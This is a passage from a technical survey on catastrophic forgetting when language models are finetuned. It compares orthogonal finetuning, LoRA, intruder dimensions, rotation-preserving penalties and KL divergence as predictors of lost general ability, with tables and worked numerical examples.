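Orthogonal finetuning (OFT) gives a cleaner test of several statistics at once. It keeps the energy, the Gram matrix and the singular values constant, so only the input singular vectors change. If any of the constant quantities determined how much a model forgets, all OFT models that start from the same weights should forget roughly the same amount.

In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared methods that train only a small share of a model's parameters, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained each model on either 50,000 worked mathematics solutions or 23,000 medical reasoning examples. They measured retention as the average score on three general tests, which covered instruction following, factual questions and varied reasoning problems. They describe their OFT transformations as approximately orthogonal, so the energy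 and singular values should stay nearly constant.

Each cell below gives the change in the new skill, followed by the change in general ability, both in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, medicine | Llama, mathematics | Llama, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT, blocks of 16 | +7.03 / −4.39 | −0.19 / −1.88 | +1.80 / −11.95 | −2.22 / −15.79 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | +11.63 / −2.60 | +2.27 / −4.57 | +2.97 / −12.30 | −1.94 / −16.26 |
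| OFT, blocks of 64 | +10.93 / −11.00 | +3.11 / −7.86 | +1.67 / −13.28 | −0.67 / −19.06 |
| OFT, blocks of 128 | +12.47 / −9.99 | +6.04 / −10.08 | +4.60 / −16.76 | +0.73 / −22.50 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | +7.17 / −7.75 | +1.55 / −10.91 | −3.56 / −16.46 | −3.10 / −28.77 |
| Full finetuning | +15.33 / −12.74 | +7.27 / −12.56 | +6.27 / −13.20 | +2.82 / −30.73 |

Although the energy stays nearly constant, Qwen's loss after mathematics training ranges from 2.60 to 11.00 points depending on the block size, and Llama's loss after medical training ranges from 15.79 to 22.50. Neither the energy nor the singular values can account for any of this variation. Block size tracks the loss better. Larger blocks let the rotation mix more inputs with one another, and the loss grows steadily with block size in three of the four columns.

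Llama's mathematics column is particularly awkward for the energy hypothesis. Full finetuning leaves every angle free to change, yet it taught the model more than OFT with blocks of 128 did and cost it less general ability. (The losses in the two Llama columns aren't quite comparable with each other, because the untuned model's general score is 53.0% in one and 56.8% in the other, although the model and tests are the same.)

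OFT still had the best overall trade-off among the parameter-efficient methods under supervised finetuning. On Qwen, OFT with blocks of 32 trained slightly fewer parameters than LoRA with rank 8, learned more in both subjects, and forgot less than half as much. A small parameter count therefore can't explain its advantage over LoRA. VeRA, which trains only scaling factors for fixed random matrices, left Qwen's general ability intact but lowered its medical score by almost 18 points.

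Something about OFT seems to help, and its geometry is a plausible explanation. But Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for all the efficient methods. A step of a given size has a different effect on a rotation than on an added correction, so LoRA might have done better at a lower rate.

The kind of training mattered more than the constraint. Huang and colleagues trained some of the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. With this method, full finetuning of Qwen improved mathematics by 12.27 points and general ability by 1.71, whereas supervised full finetuning had lowered general ability by 12.74. Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting because it changes the model's outputs less. According to *RL's Razor* (2025), the KL divergence between the finetuned and original models, measured on the new task, reliably predicts forgetting.

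### Profiles along the pretrained directions

Huang and colleagues looked for a statistic that might explain the differences between methods. They measured changes separately along each singular direction of the pretrained matrix. In their notation, $v_i$ is the $i$-th input direction and $u_i$ the matching output direction. The first profile shows how much of the old connection between the two remains:

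$$P_{\text{diag}}(i)=u_i^\top W_{\text{ft}}\,v_i .$$

Before finetuning, this equals the $i$-th singular value. The second profile shows how strongly the update $\Delta W$ acts on the same input direction:

$$E_\Delta(i)=\|\Delta W\,v_i\|^2 .$$

The profiles respond differently to rotation. Suppose a matrix stretches two perpendicular directions by 2 and 1, and finetuning rotates its inputs by 10 degrees. The first entry of $P_{\text{diag}}$ falls from 2 to 1.97, or 1.5%, while the output for the first direction moves by 0.18, or 9% of its original length. For small angles, $P_{\text{diag}}$ changes with the square of the angle, so it mostly measures stretching.

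They then compared each profile with a moving average to see whether neighbouring directions changed by similar amounts. They distinguished four patterns, which they describe as tendencies rather than strict categories.

| Pattern | Change in $P_{\text{diag}}$ | $E_\Delta$ | Where it tended to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Jagged | Smooth | Full finetuning, supervised |
| B | Smooth | A few spikes | LoRA, reinforcement learning |
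| C | Smooth | Smooth | OFT in both settings; full finetuning, reinforcement learning |
| D | Jagged | Jagged | LoRA and several variants, supervised |

Huang and colleagues associate smooth profiles with stability and pattern D with a higher chance of forgetting. This broadly fits their results, since OFT forgot less than LoRA and reinforcement learning forgot less than supervised finetuning. But full finetuning showed pattern A and forgot more than rank-8 LoRA on Qwen, in both subjects. They also do not give a correlation between jaggedness and lost accuracy. Their OFT profiles come from the version with blocks of 32, so it is unclear whether the profiles would differ for the version with blocks of 64, which forgot four times as much in mathematics.

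### Shrinking a learned rotation

The most informative experiment in *PEFT-Arena* changes the size of the rotations after training. Multiplying the trained matrix $Q$ in OFT's Cayley formula by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a smaller rotation in the same planes:

$$R(\alpha)=(I+\alpha Q)(I-\alpha Q)^{-1}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the 53-degree rotation in the earlier example shrinks to 23 degrees. Every value of $\alpha$ gives a rotation, so the energy and the singular values do not change.

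Huang and colleagues applied this to all the rotations in Qwen after training with blocks of 32. The untuned model's general score was 46.97%.

| Version of the tuned model | Mathematics (%) | General, after mathematics (%) | Medicine (%) | General, after medicine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 46.93 | 44.37 | 48.63 | 42.40 |
| All rotations at 0.8 | 46.93 | 44.82 | 49.17 | 45.76 |
| All rotations at 0.4 | 48.10 | 47.53 | 48.83 | 48.15 |
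| Rotation strength evened out across layers | 47.17 | 46.69 | 50.01 | 47.61 |
| Random 40% of blocks removed | 44.23 | 47.27 | 49.86 | 47.45 |

At 0.4, general accuracy after mathematics training rose from 44.37% to 47.53%, slightly above the untuned model, and the mathematics score rose too. These gains came from changing the amount of rotation while the energy stayed constant. Random rotations of image generators and merged OFT models, described earlier, supported the same conclusion.

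The result is also evidence that tuning had not erased the lost general ability. Reducing the rotation requires no new data, so whatever the untuned model needed to answer the general tests was still recoverable from the tuned weights.

It is less clear that the distribution of rotation across layers matters. Later layers had rotated much more than early ones, and Huang and colleagues argue that such spikes cause destructive interference. Their remedy, which scales each layer's rotation to match the average strength in the first five layers, helped, but the uniform factor of 0.4 did better in three of the four columns. Even discarding blocks at random restored general ability, though it reduced mathematical performance somewhat. All of these changes make the total update smaller, and that may be enough to explain why they help. However, the layer-by-layer method doesn't require searching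 for the best factor, whereas 0.4 may look good partly because it suited these particular tests.

Shrinking the update helps LoRA as well. When Huang and colleagues multiplied LoRA's update by a factor below one, general ability often recovered before the new skill suffered much. Many methods seemed to have their best trade-off between the two at about 0.2 to 0.3 of the full update. Supervised finetuning apparently makes too large an update whether or not it preserves angles.

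### New directions under LoRA

LoRA can give a weight matrix a leading singular vector that resembles none of the original ones, which full finetuning usually does not do. LoRA adds a product of two thin matrices to each frozen matrix, so the whole update has to fit into a few directions. If the update is strong enough, one of those directions becomes a leading singular vector of the tuned matrix.

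Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call these intruder dimensions. A singular vector $y_j$ of the tuned matrix is an intruder if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon ,$$

where $x_i$ runs over all the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would easily qualify. Its largest cosine with any of the 4,096 old vectors would be only about 0.06.

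The study examined the ten leading singular vectors of each matrix in RoBERTa, a small text classifier, and in Llama-2-7B after training on mathematics or code. LoRA models contained many intruders, except at very high ranks, where the update is no longer confined to a few directions. Fully finetuned models contained almost none, even with a generous threshold.

Within LoRA, the number of intruders tracks forgetting quite well. Shuttleworth and colleagues varied the learning rate and length of training for RoBERTa, and measured forgetting by how badly the model predicted text like its original training data. The Spearman correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task.

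As with energy in the editing experiments, a shared trend could produce some of this correlation, since longer training and higher learning rates increase both intruders and forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore intervened. They found the strongest intruder in each matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor $\lambda$:

$$W = W_0+\Delta W+(\lambda-1)\,\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top .$$

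In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, setting $\lambda = 0.3$ reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, setting $\lambda = 0.7$ also reduced it by a third, with no loss of accuracy. Raising $\lambda$ above one made forgetting worse.

This is the best causal evidence so far for a particular spectral statistic, since changing one direction per matrix made a large difference. The control is less convincing. Scaling down a neighbouring pretrained singular vector of similar strength increased forgetting, but that vector carries old knowledge, so weakening it should increase forgetting whether or not intruders cause any. The results from *PEFT-Arena* suggest a better control, which is to shrink the entire LoRA update by the same total amount. If removing intruders preserved more general ability than that, the direction would matter and not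 just the size of the update.

Intruder dimensions also fail as a general measure of forgetting. In the single-task experiments, full finetuning usually caused more forgetting than LoRA but produced almost no intruders. Shuttleworth and colleagues count intruders among the output singular vectors, which OFT's input-side rotation leaves unchanged. By their count, no OFT model has intruders, not even the Llama model that lost 22.50 points.

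The count is more useful for choosing between LoRA models trained from the same starting point. If two perform equally well on the new task, Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend picking the one with fewer intruders, which doesn't require testing old abilities. The count also helps explain forgetting over several tasks. When they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, LoRA added new intruders each time and lost its earlier skills faster than full finetuning did, the opposite of the single-task result.

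### Does undoing or preventing rotation protect a model?

If changes in the singular vectors cause the damage, restoring the old vectors should repair it. Jin and colleagues tried this in the card game by combining singular vectors from the peak checkpoint with singular values from the end of training. Performance shifted far more than when they restored the singular values. In the Llama model, restoring the leading 768 vectors recovered some accuracy under the changed rule, as did restoring the last 1,024. Restoring the leading 2,560 greatly reduced accuracy under the training rule. In Qwen, restoring the vectors hardly affected accuracy under the changed rule.

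This is weaker evidence for rotation than it seems. The singular values barely changed during training, so restoring all the singular vectors is almost the same as restoring all the old weights, which would bring back the old behaviour anyway. Only the partial restorations can show that some directions matter more than others, and they did so in one of the two models.

Jin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can recover ability lost during supervised finetuning. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.3% on six general benchmarks before mathematics training, 51.1% after supervised finetuning, and 54.6% after reinforcement learning. In the card game, reinforcement learning recovered ability only from intermediate checkpoints, and performance rarely exceeded the earlier peak. They report that both forgetting and recovery correlate with rotation of the singular vectors.

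However, the amount of rotation can't explain both. In one set of measurements, supervised finetuning turned the eight leading directions by less than 0.0001 degrees and the leading 384 by 0.9 degrees. Reinforcement learning turned them by 0.7 and 1.0 degrees, respectively. The stage that tends to restore ability therefore rotated these directions at least as much as the stage that tends to damage it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't provide a complete causal theory.

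Preventing rotation during training is a more direct test. Jin and colleagues tried a preliminary version, in which they removed the part of each update that acted on the leading singular directions. Accuracy averaged over the last five checkpoints was 8.5% with this change and 5.7% with ordinary finetuning. Both runs started at about 16%, so most of the loss still happened with the change.

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replaces this hard restriction with a penalty:

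$$\lambda\,\big\|U_k^\top (W-W_0)\,V_k\big\|_F^2 .$$

Here $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold the $k$ leading singular vectors of the pretrained matrix $W_0$, with $k = 768$ by default. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the protected block contains 3.5% of the entries. The argument for protecting it is that the loss is unusually sensitive to changes in it. In the first attention layer, a block with 5% of the entries accounted for about 20% of the squared gradient.

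The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks unrelated to the mathematics the models learned. Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a competing method, weights each training word by the probability the model already gives it.

| Model | Before training (%) | Ordinary finetuning (%) | With the penalty (%) | Dynamic Fine-Tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 53.7 |
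| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.3 | 41.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 |

The penalty roughly halved the loss of ability on the larger Qwen model and cut it by about a quarter on the smaller one. It also gave the best mathematics scores, so it didn't retain ability simply by preventing learning. Dynamic Fine-Tuning retained more on both Qwen models, but its mathematics scores were below those of the untuned models.

Dynamic Fine-Tuning raises a problem for the geometric explanation. On Qwen2.5-3B, it moved the model's activations especially far from the original, yet average accuracy on the unrelated benchmarks fell least. However, Dynamic Fine-Tuning did worst when a question counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

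The penalty doesn't isolate rotation either, despite the method's name. For example, if a diagonal matrix has entries 3 and 1 and the penalty protects only the first direction, raising the 3 to 3.5 is penalized even though it rotates nothing. Changing the upper right entry from 0 to 0.5 isn't penalized, but it turns the leading right singular vector by 10.6 degrees. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports less rotation in the models trained with the penalty, but those models also changed less in other ways.

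If $k$ covers all the singular vectors, the penalty becomes the ordinary squared distance from the starting weights. The paper reports that very large values of $k$ restrict learning too much. But a larger $k$ also makes the total penalty stronger at the same $\lambda$, so this isn't quite a fair comparison between protecting the leading directions and limiting distance. A weaker distance penalty might work as well as protecting the leading directions. Protecting 768 random directions on each side would show whether it matters that the protected directions are the leading ones.

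### How much rotation should preference tuning cause?

Almost all of this evidence comes from supervised finetuning or from reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Gemma-2-2B-it is the only model for which He and Cao mention preference data. After supervised finetuning, its developers used a reward model trained on human preferences, then averaged the models from the different stages. It showed the same nearly uniform scaling and shared rotation as the others. Some of the other models may also have gone through preference tuning, since developers often use it for instruction-tuned models, but these comparisons can't separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the earlier stages.

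The perturbation formulas give a rough estimate of how DPO should affect singular values and vectors. In the OLMo model discussed earlier, DPO changed the weights by less than 0.5% of their size. If a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with random entries undergoes a random change of 0.5%, no singular value can move by more than about 0.5% of the largest one. A typical singular vector would turn by 10 degrees or more, because its neighbors have almost the same singular value. Leading vectors with well-separated singular values would turn by a small fraction of a degree.

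Noise alone could therefore produce an average rotation of 10 degrees after DPO. In Altaf's experiment, the updates from real and scrambled preferences differed in direction but not in size, so the total rotation was probably similar. Using singular vectors to detect forgetting after preference tuning would probably require measuring which leading directions turned and towards what, and comparing the result with a run on scrambled preferences.

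## Which measure predicts forgetting best when several are compared?

The statistics discussed so far come from experiments that used different models and tests of forgetting. To compare them directly, researchers would need to compute them on the same large set of finetuned models. Researchers who study generalisation (how well a network does on examples it has not trained on) have made comparisons like this since 2019, and many promising measures did badly.

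### Lessons from predicting generalisation

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 image classifiers, one for every combination of seven training choices, including depth, learning rate and batch size, with three options each. They checked how well each of about 40 measures ranked the networks by generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. Their score, Kendall's τ, is 1 if a measure orders every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it orders every pair incorrectly, and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance.

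A useless measure can get a good score. Jiang and colleagues describe a hypothetical measure that ranks networks by depth alone and orders networks of equal depth at random. On their networks it would reach a τ of 0.36, close to some of the best real measures. Its score fell to 0.11 when Jiang and colleagues varied one training choice at a time and averaged the results.

Some real measures correlated with generalisation in the wrong direction. In theory, networks should generalise better when the largest singular value of each layer is small, but a measure based on this idea had a τ of −0.54. Distance from the starting weights had a τ of −0.26, so networks whose weights had moved further tended to generalise better. For this second measure, τ was 0.53 when only depth varied.

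A training choice can also affect both a measure and generalisation, even if the measure itself has no effect on generalisation. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested whether each measure still carried information about generalisation when they held up to two training choices fixed. In DPO, $\beta$ is such a choice because it affects both the energy and how far the model drifts from its reference.

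A measure's average accuracy can also hide settings where it fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of networks that differed in one training choice and recorded how often each of 24 measures correctly predicted which network generalised better. Every measure had at least one pair of settings for which its prediction was wrong with every random seed. The paper also discarded comparisons where the difference in generalisation was within the noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths. Many of the differences in the preference-tuning tables might also be too small to pass this filter.

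Dziugaite and colleagues use a simple classifier to explain why a good predictor need not be a cause. The classifier outputs yes when $w^\top x$ is positive, so doubling $w$ changes none of its outputs, yet a standard bound on its error depends on the length of $w$. That length can help predict error when it results from ordinary training, because easy data lead to short vectors, but shortening $w$ afterwards would not improve the classifier.

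Ignoring function-preserving changes to the weights isn't enough to make a measure good. The path norm, which combines the weights along every route through a network, doesn't change when one layer grows and the next shrinks to compensate. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained an image classifier with two common optimisers at the same learning rate. The test error barely differed, but on small training sets the path norm was around 100,000 with one optimiser and around 0.1 with the other.

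A measure based on functions worked better. It estimates how likely randomly drawn weights are to fit the training data, and it correctly tracked which datasets were harder. But it is computed without using the trained network, so it could not distinguish finetuning runs that caused a lot of forgetting from those that caused little.

### When pooled and separate trends disagree

Some researchers have long predicted a network's quality from the singular values of its weight matrices alone. In many trained networks, the number of eigenvalues of the Gram matrix (the squared singular values) near a large value $\lambda$ falls off roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$. A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means that more eigenvalues are very large. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (2020) presents the theory that better models should have smaller exponents, which would let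 people judge a model without any data.

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, tested the exponent on about 150 image classifiers from a public competition. One task had four groups of networks, and the networks in each group had the same depth. Within every group, more accurate networks had smaller exponents, as the theory predicts, with rank correlations from −0.25 to −0.87. When they pooled the groups, the trend reversed (Simpson's paradox), and more accurate networks had larger exponents. The trend for the largest singular value also reversed: more accurate networks had larger values within groups but smaller values in the pooled data.

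The same thing could easily happen with forgetting. As an invented example, suppose two DPO runs raise the energy by 4 and 6 units and lose 1 and 2 points of accuracy, while two SimPO runs raise it by 1 and 3 units and lose 10 and 12 points. A larger rise goes with a larger loss within each method, but the two runs with the largest rises overall lost the least accuracy.

Martin and Mahoney recommend multiplying the exponent by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, which removes the reversal. They think this explains why the combined measure has worked well on other collections of models. But in their tables for the other competition task, the rank correlation between the combined measure and accuracy was between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six groups, and 0.70 in the sixth, which is the wrong direction. The plain exponent did better on that task, with an average correlation of −0.41.

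A more recent measure has a firmer statistical basis. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derive one from the final layer of a network, under simplifying assumptions about training. With the best choice of its one free parameter, it equals a constant plus

$$\frac12\log\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues}}{\text{geometric mean of the eigenvalues}} .$$

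The Gram matrix in the opening example has eigenvalues $3\pm\sqrt5$, with an arithmetic mean of 3 and a geometric mean of 2, so this term is 0.20. The term would be zero if all eigenvalues were equal. Wilson and colleagues report that the measure predicts quality well across image classifiers and two families of language models.

Neither measure is likely to help predict forgetting, though, because both depend only on singular values, which are nearly the same in OFT models that forgot very different amounts. A measure can be good at ranking separately trained models and still be useless for comparing models finetuned from the same base.

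Even for generalisation, a measure that works in one setting may not work in another. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) tested measures on corrupted photographs and found their usefulness depended strongly on the conditions.

### Four tests for a predictor of forgetting

These studies suggest four tests for a weight statistic that is supposed to predict forgetting:

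- Association within one method. Among runs of the same method from the same reference model, those in which the statistic changes more should forget more.
- Association across methods. The same relationship should hold for DPO, SimPO, LoRA and so on, so that equal changes in the statistic go with equal forgetting whichever method produced them.
- Added value. The statistic should predict forgetting better than something simpler, such as the distance the weights have moved or the number of training steps.
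- Effect under intervention. Changing the statistic while leaving as much else as possible alone should change how much the model forgets.

A statistic can track forgetting in some comparisons but not in others. The number of intruder dimensions, for example, tracks it among LoRA models but not across finetuning methods.

Nobody seems to have checked whether hyperspherical energy helps predict forgetting once the distance the weights moved is known. There has also been no intervention experiment on preference tuning as clean as the one on image generators.

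### KL divergence against the alternatives

*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, has the most useful comparison of predictors of forgetting. They wanted to know why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised finetuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tested the language model for forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, commonsense and programming. Reinforcement learning barely changed these scores as the new skill improved, while supervised finetuning lowered them, most of all after training on mathematics.

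Testing many candidate explanations on language models would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers built a much smaller version of the problem. They first trained a three-layer network on two tasks, with 500 images for each. One task was to recognise items of clothing. The other was to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so for a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all counted as correct. They then finetuned the network on the parity task alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. By varying the learning rate and saving checkpoints during training, they collected about 500 results for each training method.

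They fitted forgetting as a quadratic function of each candidate measure and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the fit explains. All figures in this table come from the small network.

| Measure of change from the base model | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the base model's answers (forward) | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the tuned model's answers (reverse) | 0.93 |
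| Total variation between the output distributions | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference distance between the output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weights: largest singular value of the change | 0.58 |
| Weights: squared change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights: sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activations: two distance measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |

KL divergence was clearly the best predictor of forgetting, even though it was measured on the new task, without any images of clothing. Results from reinforcement learning and supervised finetuning fell on the same curve relating KL divergence to forgetting. The weight measures accounted for between a third and three fifths of the variation in forgetting, which was sometimes absent after large weight changes and severe after small ones.

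Part of the 0.96 may reflect a shared trend, because KL divergence and forgetting both tend to grow during training. But the size of the weight change usually grows too, so a shared trend can't explain why KL divergence did so much better. The table pools several methods, so the weight measures might still do well within a single one.

For language models, the corresponding R² for KL divergence is 0.71. *RL's Razor* attributes the difference to noise in estimating KL divergence and accuracy. It doesn't report R² for the weight measures on language models, so how much better KL divergence predicts forgetting there is unknown.

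The comparison included no angular measure of the weights, such as energy, the Gram matrix or the rotation of singular vectors. The sparsity and rank of the weight change were also tested, but were rejected without an R². The closest thing to an angular measure is a separate test of the language models' activations, which checks whether Wikipedia paragraphs that the base model represents similarly are still similar after finetuning. On a scale where 1 means no change, the score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised finetuning, at similar accuracy on the new task. This score describes the geometry of the model's representations of particular texts, so it can't be computed from the weights alone.

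Adding energy to the comparison would take little compute, because the small network's widest layer has only 512 neurons, or 130,816 pairs. About 500 results per method would be enough to test whether energy is associated with forgetting within and across methods, and whether it improves predictions based on distance alone.

### Changing the KL divergence on purpose

The small network also allowed a fairly direct intervention. The parity task has many correct ways of answering, some closer to the base model's behavior than others. Suppose that, when shown an even digit, the base model answers "4" 50% of the time, "8" 30% of the time, and an odd digit the remaining 20%. Training it to always answer "4" gives a reverse KL divergence of 0.69. Training it to answer only "4" and "8", in their original 5:3 ratio, gives 0.22, the lowest possible value for a model that is always right.

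Supervised finetuning forgot more than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues used arbitrary correct labels, but less when they used these closest correct answers as labels. This is good evidence that forgetting depends on the choice of target rather than the training algorithm. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of KL divergence, since a closer target probably also requires smaller changes to the weights and activations.

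One of their experiments bears on preference tuning. On the chemistry questions, they compared two methods that learn from the model's own answers with two that learn from fixed answers. One of the fixed-answer methods was SimPO, trained to prefer correct answers over another model's mistakes. It behaved like supervised finetuning, moving the model further in KL divergence than the methods that used the model's own answers. Standard DPO also learns from fixed pairs, so it may have the same weakness, although its reference model should limit the movement somewhat.

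The rest of the evidence comes from a different kind of training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separates preference tuning, which is largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, from reinforcement learning on answers a program can check. The reinforcement learning in *RL's Razor* uses checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to preference tuning.

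### A weaker result on other models

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across models, methods and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge, or an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. They measured forgetting as the average loss on the tasks they had not trained on, which included mathematics and two safety tests.

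This figure is a correlation, not an R². Its square, 0.27, is fairer to compare with 0.71, although 0.27 comes from a straight line and 0.71 from a curve. The table below shows the 18 results behind the correlation, with each cell giving the points lost on other tasks, then the KL divergence on the new task.

| Model and new task | Finetuned on its own correct answers | Finetuned on a larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
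|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

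The correlation is weak in large part because the tasks are pooled. The arithmetic puzzle produces far larger KL divergences than the other tasks without a matching increase in forgetting. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for both knowledge and arithmetic, though each figure rests on only six results. KL divergence may therefore be a reasonable guide to forgetting within one task, but a threshold for one task won't carry over to another. For example, Qwen lost 14 points at a KL divergence of 3.0, while Llama lost none at 70.6.

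Even the correlations within tasks overstate how well KL divergence predicts forgetting, because they depend largely on reinforcement learning, which always has both low KL divergence and little forgetting. When only the two kinds of supervised finetuning are compared, the one with the larger KL divergence forgot more in just two of the six rows. Chen and colleagues also note that the relationship is less regular in this comparison.

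This is a problem for the added-value test, because anyone could have predicted the main pattern before training from whether the model would learn from answers it was producing at the time. In all six rows, reinforcement learning lost at most 1.6 points and supervised finetuning lost at least 3.0. KL divergence adds little to that prediction in these 18 results, though the sample is small.

Further experiments by Chen and colleagues support the view that the source of the training answers matters. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning hardly changed the trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. By contrast, supervised finetuning caused much less forgetting when the current model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers written only once, by the initial model, did not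 have this benefit.

Of the measures compared directly so far, KL divergence is still the best-supported predictor of forgetting. But both studies average forgetting over several benchmarks, so neither tests whether KL divergence can predict which abilities survive.

### Why weights alone are not enough

How much a weight change matters depends on which inputs the layer receives. Take a layer with two neuron vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose inputs are usually about 1 in size along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. Compare two possible changes:

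$$\text{A: } (1,0)\to(1,\,0.1)\qquad\qquad \text{B: } (0,1)\to(0.1,\,1).$$

The two changes are the same size, and each shrinks the angle between the neuron vectors from 90 to 84.3 degrees and raises the energy from 1.41 to 1.49. They also produce the same singular values and, apart from the order of the neurons, the same Gram matrix. But in change A the new weight multiplies the small coordinate, so the first output moves by about 0.001. In change B it multiplies the large coordinate, so the second output moves by about 0.1, which is ten times that output's usual size.

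Suppose Yuan's model sorts queries using inputs along the first coordinate and extracts fields using inputs along the second. Change B would damage sorting but not extraction, and change A would do the opposite. We couldn't tell which ability was lost from any statistic in the example, because each has the same value in both cases.

Knowing the inputs solves this part of the problem. If $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over a task's inputs (the same matrix that fact-editing methods use), the average squared change in the layer's output is

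$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W^\top x\|^2=\operatorname{tr}\big(\Delta W^\top C\,\Delta W\big).$$

With the inputs above, this is 0.000001 for change A and 0.01 for change B. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary squared size of the weight change. Anyone who uses plain distance to predict damage is therefore assuming that the task uses all input directions equally.

A large change in one layer's output may still be harmless if later layers ignore it. Gradients take this into account. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss on an old task, a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ raises that loss by about $g^\top\Delta\theta$. Near a minimum of the old loss, $g$ is close to zero and says little, so researchers often use the Fisher matrix $F$, which measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to each direction in weight space. For small changes,

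$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta .$$

A weight measure that uses $F$ from the old task's inputs therefore estimates how far the model's outputs have moved on that task. It should predict forgetting better than any measure that doesn't use the data.

In *RL's Razor*, the importance-weighted measure in the table, which uses a Fisher matrix computed on the old task, predicted forgetting no better than the largest singular value of the weight change, which uses no data. Both had an R² of 0.58. One possible reason is that the approximation behind the Fisher-weighted measure holds only for small changes, and some of these runs may have changed the weights a lot. DPO makes much smaller changes than most finetuning, so the approximation might work better there, but nobody seems to have tested it.

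Shenfeld and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they looked at gradients over single training steps. For each step in the small network, they compared the direction of the update with the direction that would most increase the loss on clothing. Steps that moved the outputs further on the parity task tended to point more in that harmful direction. This links KL divergence to damage at individual steps, not only through totals that grow together over a run.

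Measures like these require examples of the abilities they are meant to protect. Anyone with those examples could test the tuned model on them directly, so the measures would be most useful before or during training. A developer could compute $C$ or $F$ once for each ability on the reference model and then check which abilities a proposed update is likely to disturb. With separate matrices for sorting and extraction, the developer could get a different prediction for each ability from the same update, which neither hyperspherical energy nor a single KL divergence can provide.

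## Do weight statistics track the diversity of a tuned model's answers?

A model can keep its knowledge and still give almost the same answer every time. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) asked the tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B to name a US national park, and all eight answers they print are Yellowstone. After they restored six of its layers to their pretrained weights, eight answers named eight different parks.

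### Within a prompt, across prompts, within an answer

Distinct-n does not distinguish between a model that gives similar answers to one prompt, one that gives similar answers across prompts, and one that repeats words inside a single answer. Suppose one model answers a question with "red red red red" and then "blue blue blue blue", while another answers "the sea is calm" both times. If we pool each model's answers, Distinct-1 is 0.25 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, although only the first varied its answer.

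RoPO, the version of DPO that rotates weights, has higher Distinct-n scores, but Yang and colleagues appear to have scored one answer per question. If so, the scores don't measure whether the model would answer the same question differently next time.

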